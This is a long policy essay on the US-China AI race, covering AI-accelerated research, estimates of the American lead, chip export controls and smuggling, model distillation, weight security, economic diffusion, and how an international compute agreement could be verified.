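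Anthropic's staff estimate their own productivity gain at about twelvefold, but such estimates can be badly wrong. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a trial in which software developers thought AI was making them faster when it made their tasks take 19% longer. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the trial is better evidence about the reliability of self-reports than about the effect of current models.

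Faster coding also does not necessarily speed up research by the same amount, as Kwa, a METR researcher, argues. If coding takes half the time of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before.

Still, the acceleration was larger than some specialists had expected. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. thezvi adds that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. With public models alone, one could argue that progress had continued at its old pace except for one jump. A rival government that watches only public releases could therefore miss the speed-up.

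Google DeepMind's findings were more modest. Its October 2026 safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant overall acceleration in AI research. A Russian article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026; roughly, "Google claims self-improving AI; the company's own report sees no acceleration"), describes the details. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed a person's help. People also chose the research directions and designed the experiments. The report drew on a survey of 12 senior staff.

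DeepMind's internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 1.3 times as fast, which is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The difference was not statistically significant, but roughly six months is a short time in which to detect a change of that size. The two companies' results are therefore compatible with each other and with a real but moderate speed-up.

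Google's executives have sounded more confident about self-improvement than DeepMind's report. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was starting on the path to recursive self-improvement. In late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks. More compute and investment could also explain much of this progress, and DeepMind's report gave that explanation for Argon.

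### How much depends on copying

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both belong to the American side of the race. Their results suggest that AI can speed up the leader, but the American lead over China grows only if Chinese developers don't get the same speed-up soon afterwards. Suppose the follower is eight months behind and AI doubles the leader's pace. Two years later, the gap depends on when the follower speeds up too:

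| When the follower's pace doubles | Gap, in months of progress at the old pace | How late the follower is |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 32 | 16 months |
| After eight months, when its models reach the level that sped up the leader | 16 | 8 months |
| At once, because it copies the leader's methods | 8 | 4 months |

A follower that speeds up eight months after the leader is like the smaller economy in Davidson's equation. Its lag in time stays the same, but it falls further behind in capability. Sytsma combines the effects of self-improvement and copying in λx, which is positive when self-improvement outweighs copying. Nobody has measured λx for the United States and China, and it can't be inferred from a speed-up at one American company.

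The methods behind the speed-up might spread. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld the details from METR's report partly for commercial reasons and partly because they could help others go faster. If a written description could help competitors, a leak or a few departing employees might too.

Knowing the methods is not enough if they require chips the follower doesn't have. Sytsma's essay *Decisive Economic Advantage* makes a similar point about DeepSeek's R1, which nearly matched American models through greater efficiency. A country can close a gap in capability this way and still lack the computing power to use AI as widely as its rival does. Over the next year, the lag of Chinese models, measured in months, should grow if their developers can't get the same speed-up and shrink if they copy it quickly.

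## How large the American lead is and what export controls have done to it

The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an American lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. Two months later K3 was ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

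Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Some of the difference is because Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models do worse. The article also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the Chinese GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests the gap may be growing to nine. Six to nine months still seems the best estimate, and it is close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI found for earlier years.

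### Why the estimates differ

The smallest estimates of the American lead are usually percentage differences in test scores. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that in early October the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by only 3% on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles (81.1 against 83.4), down from 15% earlier in the year. Scores on tests like this differ little once the best models get most answers right. In tests by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on competition mathematics and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On abstract puzzles that the models were less likely to have seen, they scored 46% and 79%.

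To combine its test results, CAISI uses a method that examiners use to compare students. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, based on which models solved which tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. On a task that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

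The estimated gap also depends on who picks the tests. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report and about eight months behind on CAISI's. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar split across 17 tests, with open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and its questions may end up in the training data, so the private tests are probably the better guide. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, but it belongs to a government with a stake in the answer. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap in the spring, while Artificial Analysis's showed a steady one.

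Some estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which only roughly matches a comparison of China with the United States. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

The gap also varies by skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model from June matched an American model from December in overall capability, and an American model from February in hacking. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

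A model a few months behind can still be much weaker if the best models have just improved sharply. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 real flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the strongest American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the American models reached step 28.5. But K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which is enough to threaten a small, badly defended network.

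Apart from test results, the United States leads by about seven to one in computing power and about ten to one in revenue. But customers don't always need the best model. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven CAISI tests, and the American coding company Cursor built its own model on a Chinese one, according to The Decoder.

Chip production is harder to compare because Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but relies on Taiwan to make them. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, lacks the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines, so it produces good chips more slowly and at higher cost. Chinese suppliers are taking over their home market, but that market is short of chips.

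Even agreement on the size of the American lead might not settle whether the country should slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could risk slowing down, and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks they keep mistaking Chinese ambitions and resources for progress at the frontier. If so, they will think the lead is too small to risk slowing down, however large it becomes.

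### The chip limits, from 2022 to 2025

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the American chip rules. It measures chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

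The first rule, of 7 October 2022, required a licence to sell China any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. It also restricted chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips but equally fast processors. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model R1 was built on, on 2,048 H800s, a type of chip that Nvidia had been free to sell to China.

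The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) closed this gap by dropping the link-speed test. Any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, as did chips above 1,600 with high enough performance per square millimetre. This density test stopped buyers from getting around the limit with many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a processor weak enough to pass and fast memory that made it good at running models.

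| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | American rules on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licences case by case since January 2026 |

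In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control where chips went in the rest of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on 15 January, would have exempted 18 close allies from most limits and capped chip exports to most other countries. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) notes that the rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and never enforced it.

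### The reversals on H20 and H200

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It agreed in July to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from those sales. By then the Chinese government was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025 Trump went much further and allowed sales of the H200, which is more than six times as powerful as the H20, with the US government taking a 25% cut. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) describes the H200 as about 18 months behind Nvidia's best. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The conditions include testing of every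 shipment by an American laboratory and a cap on sales to China at half of what the seller ships to American customers (Federal Register, 2026).

Few H200 chips reached China at first. Nvidia got a licence for small amounts in February but had earned nothing from it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. In July the official in charge of US export controls told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. China let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August, but most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

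Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without a public explanation. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Together they have about 40% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre. Beijing has thus kept out chips that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell, to give Chinese chipmakers customers.

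China also has export controls, and in April 2025 it began requiring licences to export several rare earths, in response to American tariffs. On 9 October it extended the rules to foreign products that contain small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with special scrutiny for advanced chips. This copied the American method of claiming authority over goods made abroad with American technology. Ten days earlier, Washington had issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended its trade blacklists to companies at least half owned by those already listed. China then suspended the October rules, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025).

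### Rented and smuggled chips

None of these limits clearly barred Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. The 2023 rule banned exports "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly mention computing sold as a service. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now says such rentals have been illegal since 2023, which will surprise companies that built data centres to offer them. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3, the model that seemed to erase the American lead, on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand, as the researcher Ryan Fedasiuk mentions in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. Those servers are some of the best American hardware.

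The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of full speed, that many chips would need some fifty years to repeat the training run for Grok 4, though a company could still use them for experiments. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit must have a licence by 17 February 2027.

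The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, although the same chips can train language models. It also calls for data centres to know their customers' customers, so its effectiveness depends largely on how closely officials check.

Smugglers move the physical chips. The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was once Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Its Malaysian unit imported $4.6 billion of hardware in about a year, according to a Financial Times investigation relayed in NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that many of the chips went on to China and sold there for several times the retail price. Some of Megaspeed's business was legal, including computing it rented to Alibaba from Malaysia, according to Hindustan Times' *The Alice Huang associate accused of funneling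 Nvidia chips to China*. Megaspeed says all its business is lawful.

American enforcement has been slow. Officials began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, and the company is now under criminal investigation. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the government has charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations but has announced no charges against Megaspeed. According to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, BIS staff faced unusual restrictions on their inquiries in 2025 and then paused their work at the Justice Department's request. BIS says it enforces the rules strictly as written.

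The case became a scandal this autumn, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting to a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Fedasiuk thinks this made the government more willing to restrict rentals. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions that Nvidia's B300 chips were found in a data centre used by China Telecom, another sign of leakage.

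### From chips to models

In June 2026 the US government moved from restricting chips to restricting models, barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5. American export law already treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But a ban by nationality affects allies and foreign engineers at American companies as much as it affects China. The ban has since ended. The November rule also removed the unenforced control on model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), so the main American controls are again on hardware.

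Hardware controls don't stop a rival from distilling an American model, which means training its own model on the American model's answers. The most useful answers show the reasoning step by step, which is one reason American companies hide that reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors, but distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers often distill their own models to make smaller ones.

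In an advisory on 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. The advisory named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Several Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on it, according to Tom's Hardware.

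The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quotes an American official who says Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would trail by twice as long without American work to follow. That is closer to the official's view, though the estimate also includes the effects of training materials and published methods.

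The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's model is relatively weak at hacking. American companies block many requests for attack code, so their models provide fewer examples to copy. Moonshot may also have cared less about hacking, or lacked the compute to train for it. Distillation is therefore a plausible source of much of K3's general ability, but one model's uneven performance isn't enough to tell how much it contributed.

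### What the controls have achieved

Smuggled chips sell for several times the retail price, which is good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese companies, since buyers would not pay that much if the chips were easy to get. Chinese companies have also moved large amounts of data abroad to train on rented chips. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. DeepSeek is rewriting its software for Huawei's chips, which takes engineers away from improving its models.

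Critics of the controls point out that Chinese models still trailed by an average of only seven months from 2023 to 2025, and Bloomberg Intelligence's analyst thinks their progress casts doubt on whether American supremacy can last. Scarcity probably did force Chinese developers to become efficient, which is one explanation for their progress. But an efficient developer would do better still with more chips, and American companies can adopt the methods that DeepSeek publishes. Another explanation is that the rules had long gaps. Chinese companies could buy H800s until late 2023 and rent better chips until last month, so their success is weak evidence of what a strict policy would do.

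The cost to American companies is easier to see. Huang has estimated the Chinese market for AI chips at $50 billion a year, and each sale lost to Huawei helps fund a competitor. Selling to China would also preserve some leverage, since Washington can only threaten to cut off chips that China still buys. But China was subsidising its chipmakers long before 2022, and it has been rejecting H200s that Nvidia is allowed to sell. Loosening American rules now would recover only part of this market, because Beijing would decide how much its companies could buy.

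A rough calculation shows how much of the gap computing power could explain. Training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these have the same effect as a fifteenfold annual increase in compute. If Chinese developers owned a seventh as much compute as American developers and had equally good algorithms, they would reach each level nearly nine months later. But they rent about two-fifths of the compute they use, which raises the ratio from a seventh to nearly a quarter and cuts the delay to six and a half months. Ending all the rentals would set them back a little over two months.

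These results are close to the measured gap, but that may be a coincidence. The calculation assumes that the largest training runs in each country differ by the same ratio as total computing power. It also leaves out copying and differences in skill, and DeepSeek R1 matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the training compute.

The main uncertainty is how many chips China would have bought without the controls. If it would now have half as much computing power as the United States, the same arithmetic gives a delay of three months without the controls, so they have roughly doubled the gap. If Chinese companies could not have afforded many more chips than they have, the controls have added very little. Huawei might have grown more slowly if Nvidia had been free to compete with it, in which case the controls have lengthened the American lead for now but will shorten it later.

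Recent events don't settle whether export controls have widened the American lead. The gap seems to have grown this autumn, but American companies also made distillation harder and sped up their own research, which could also explain this. The November rule can't be the cause, since a new model takes months to train. The licence deadline in February will be a somewhat better test. If the controls work, Chinese developers that relied on rented chips should fall behind those with enough chips at home.

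## What a leader would need in place to make a lead last

A country would need more than export controls to turn a lead of six to nine months into lasting power. Its allies would have to withhold the same goods, its companies would have to guard their models and methods, and its economy would have to use AI widely. Its government would need enough authority to stop profitable sales, and other countries would need a reason not to join forces against the leader.

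### Withholding technology

Britain tried for more than a century to keep its industrial technology at home. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 that banned the export of machinery or the emigration of skilled workers.

The bans worked best while few people abroad understood the machines. A spinning mule reached Philadelphia in 1783, but a mechanic there failed to assemble it. Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, another spinning machine, in 1769. Americans first ran it successfully around 1790, after Samuel Slater emigrated from Derbyshire and rebuilt it from memory. Slater had left after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded another mechanic. Jeremy also points to market forces and technical limits, so the bans probably explain only part of the twenty-year delay.

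Some later inventions crossed the Atlantic much faster. The historian Frank Garmon describes how Henry Wansey, an English cloth manufacturer, visited an American mill in the 1790s and found a new type of shuttle that he had only recently introduced in his own. The mill's workers had built the machinery from British models.

British customs officers couldn't stop machinery smuggling. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance, according to the blog post *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) found from government records that the policy also became contradictory. Parliament let skilled workers leave from 1824 but kept controls on machines until 1843. Machine makers lost foreign customers so that other British manufacturers would face less competition. The mathematician Charles Babbage complained about this in *On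 the Exportation of Machinery*, a chapter of an 1832 book, and Nvidia has made similar complaints about the Chinese market.

From 1949, a coalition of Western governments coordinated its lists of exports banned to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The committee worked by informal consensus, and its members enforced the lists unevenly, according to the encyclopedia article *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*. In the best-known violation, described by Wikipedia, a Japanese and a Norwegian company supplied the Soviet Union with eight computer-controlled machines for milling propellers between 1982 and 1984. American officials said the machines helped make Soviet submarines quieter.

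Soviet computers fell years behind Western ones, but central planning would have held them back anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the delay CoCom's export controls caused. CoCom's 17 members agreed in November 1993 that controls aimed at the East no longer made sense, so they closed the committee the following March, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser group that replaced it.

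The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* concludes that American controls alone will not be enough and calls for a new CoCom with effective enforcement. Part of this is in place, since the Netherlands and Japan also restrict sales of chipmaking machines. But CoCom's members shared an enemy that bought little from them, whereas China is a major customer of most American allies. The Pax Silica group includes countries from Japan to Qatar, but governments agree more readily to secure their own supplies than to give up sales. Washington also weakens its case when it takes a cut of Nvidia's H200 sales to China while asking the Dutch to sell less.

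### Protecting weights and methods

A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't need a skilled engineer to rebuild the model. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar scale to research methods, which are harder to protect because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

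| Level | Attackers it should stop | What protecting research methods takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Good company practice; access only for those who need it |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and most insiders | Formal classification, separate networks, checks on staff |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated systems and sites, intensive vetting |
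| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations | The strictest isolation, with limits on remote work, travel and communication |

Companies publish little about how well they meet these levels. The protections Anthropic adopted in May 2025 were designed to stop criminals and most other thieves, but not the most capable states, which puts them at about level 3. A detailed standard for level 5, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that some measures at the top levels would take years of preparation and might need government support, so probably no company has reached them yet. The Hugging Face incident also exposed weaknesses inside OpenAI's network, but is weaker evidence of how well the company keeps outsiders out.

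Strict secrecy would probably slow research, since at its top levels people would know only their own part of the work. If it slowed American research by a tenth, the United States would lose a little over a month of its lead each year. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be about seven months further behind without American work to follow, so the slowdown might be worth accepting for several years. But part of that seven months comes from distillation and published methods, which even perfect protection of weights and secrets would not stop.

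### Spreading AI through the economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology first. He argues that great powers rise by spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy, such as electricity. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) notes that he draws on the history of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. Germany led in chemicals around 1900, for example, but the United States gained more by using machine tools and standard parts in many industries. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which used computers more widely. In Ding's account, the successful countries trained large numbers of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

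On this view, a lead of a few months matters little. In *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding says he expects a "diffusion marathon" that lasts decades. The Wire China reports that he thinks the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. Ding (2023) told a Senate committee that his argument is mainly about economic growth and applies less to other ways AI could affect national security.

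Current data don't show clearly which country uses AI more.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people aged 15–64 who used generative AI in early 2026 (Microsoft) | 31.3% | 16.4%, from incomplete data |
| National estimates | About 40% of workers use it at work | More than 50% of the population use it |
| Businesses that use AI | 24.6% of all firms; 40.7% of those with 250 or more staff | More than 30% of large manufacturers |

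Microsoft's figure for China implies roughly 160 million users. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) gives an official total more than four times as high. Microsoft bases its estimates mainly on Windows computers and its own products, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), so it probably misses many Chinese people who use local apps on their phones. If the official total is roughly right, a larger share of people use AI in China than in the United States. 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Microsoft's report, shows that the American share had risen to 33% by the second quarter, which ranked 21st in the world. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1%.

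But 76% of Chinese users ask chatbots questions, which may add little to economic power. Business use matters more for Ding's argument, and the two countries look closer on that measure. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026) uses Census Bureau surveys to show that the share of American firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in eleven months. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) reports a higher rate among large firms in the same surveys. The comparison is rough because the Chinese estimate covers only manufacturers. It comes from Ekonomist's *Çin yapay zekada hız kesmiyor* (2026), a Turkish article based on a China Daily report.

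The White House is more confident. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when the countries that industrialised first pulled away from the rest. It finds the United States first on most measures of AI investment, performance and adoption. But its main international evidence on adoption is that the United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing power, which shows where the chips are, not who uses them. It also notes that only 19% of ChatGPT's traffic came from the United States.

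Most companies that use AI have yet to see much benefit. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. These findings support Ding's view that the economic effects of a new technology take time.

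The strongest objection to Ding is that AI may be able to spread itself. Companies took decades to benefit from electricity because they had to redesign factories and retrain workers. They would need much less redesign and retraining to use an AI that can do a whole job from written instructions. The Council of Economic Advisers leaves this kind of AI out of its analysis. Programming already shows how quickly use can grow when AI does the work. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that in the first quarter developers put code changes online 78% more often than a year earlier.

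Programming is an easy case, though, because the work is already digital and programmers can test the results. A hospital or factory also has to connect AI to its equipment, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. More capable AI would probably shorten the decades Ding describes considerably without removing these delays. It would also make chips and electricity more important than the number of trained engineers. The United States has far more chips, but China builds infrastructure quickly, which Sytsma considers a possible route to a lasting lead. Ekonomist reports that China's AI computing capacity grew by 177% in the year to June.

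### Directing companies, and the danger at home

To stop other countries from copying its technology, a leader would have to block many profitable sales. Forethought doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do this. American companies could lose foreign customers to Chinese rivals, and shutting out other democracies would conflict with many Americans' values.

The US government can stop chip sales, but its reversals on the H20 and H200 suggest it struggles to keep to one policy. China's government has more control and has held back H200s that its own developers badly need.

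More control is also dangerous, because a small group that seized power could use that control to pursue the lasting dominance that Forethought describes. Anyone who seizes a country today still needs officials, soldiers and workers, who can refuse orders. If obedient AI systems ran the government and much of the economy, the group would need far fewer people. It could then block the sales that spread technology, and few people could stop it. The country might keep its lead for decades, but most of its citizens would have no say in how the group used the lead.

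A democracy could reduce this risk by requiring Congress and the courts to approve the most far-reaching powers, and by keeping several companies independent of one another. These checks would also slow policy and give companies more chances to lobby against it. Removing them to protect the lead would still be a mistake, since much of the argument for an American lead is that democracies would use AI with more restraint.

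### Giving other countries a reason to accept the leader

Other countries are less likely to resist a leader that offers them something and can't easily take it back. Intelsat gave its members shares and votes, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with civilian nuclear power to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. A leader in AI could guarantee other countries access to chips and models, or give its allies a say in how it uses its most powerful systems.

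American guarantees have not lasted long. The Trump administration dropped the chip rule that favoured close allies, and this year's temporary ban on foreign users of Anthropic's best models also covered citizens of allied countries. A government that builds its health service or army around American AI now has to consider that Washington might cut off access again.

Access to China's open-weight models is harder to revoke, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it whatever Beijing later decides. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) describes a race between the United States and China to get other countries to adopt their models, with DeepSeek gaining users across Africa, helped by partnerships with firms such as Huawei. But a leader that released its best weights would give up its lead. China has less to lose from doing so while it is behind, and it might stop releasing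 its best models if it moved ahead.

### What the United States and China have now

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Controls the best chips together with its allies, but is losing leverage as China makes more of its own | Has leverage through rare earths, but no coalition |
| Secrecy | Probably lacks protection against the most capable state hackers | Publishes many of its models, so has less to hide |
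| Adoption | Has the strongest AI companies and growing business use | Probably has wider public use and builds quickly; Ding doubts that it spreads technology well |
| Command | Has the legal powers, but uses them inconsistently | Has strong control over companies, with few checks on abuse |
| Commitment | Has close allies, but has made them less sure of access to its AI | Offers open models and training, but has few close allies |

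The United States is strongest at denying rivals access to technology, but this advantage is probably shrinking. If China took the lead, it would be better able than the United States to direct its companies, but other countries might trust it less once they depended on it.

Neither country can simply add the strengths it lacks, because some of these strengths weaken others. Tighter secrecy makes it harder to share AI with allies, and wide sales abroad make the AI easier to copy. Building top-level security or winning back allies' confidence would also take years, so an American government that wanted a lasting lead would first need to keep its lead for several years.

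## Whether an agreement could be verified

A government that doubts its lead will last may prefer an agreement, but only if it can tell whether its rival is complying. Inspectors would have to establish that each country's declared chips do only what the agreement allows, and that neither country has a large stock of undeclared chips. Checking the declared chips is mostly a measurement problem, and engineers have made quick progress on it in 2026. Looking for undeclared chips means searching for something that may not exist, and the search gets harder as a violation needs less computing.

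*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six layers of verification: security features built into chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors that measure physical signs such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. Each layer, once fully developed, could in principle verify an agreement without the others, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. Even weak layers can be useful in combination. In the invented example of a mutual slowdown, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection passed 40%. Two methods that each had a 25% chance of catching a violation would together have a 44% chance, provided they failed for unrelated reasons.

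Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) examines how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that an outsider can check, and discusses approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Judging by the labels, oversight includes inspections and interviews, proof includes re-running declared work, and infrastructure includes monitoring equipment in data centres. The paper doesn't bind either government, and it calls for more research and testing. But inspectors will need equipment that both sides trust, and joint research is probably the best way to get it.

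### How fast a violation could go

A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their full speed does 4×10^18 operations a second, so it reaches 10^24 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 in about 290. It draws roughly 14 megawatts, including cooling. The table applies the same arithmetic to other sizes. Its last column follows *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which studied how small a data centre must be for outsiders not to notice it.

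| H100s at the site | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Could outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 290 days | 79 years | Very unlikely; it fits in a shipping container |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 29 days | 8 years | Difficult; its cooling looks like a hospital's |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 3 days | 290 days | Usually, unless the owner hides it |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | Very likely, though not certain if the owner hides it |

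Whether inspectors can confirm a violation within the breakout time depends heavily on the limit. If they need a month to confirm a suspicion, they are fast enough to enforce a limit of 10^26 on a site with 10,000 chips, but the same site could reach ten times a limit of 10^24 in that month.

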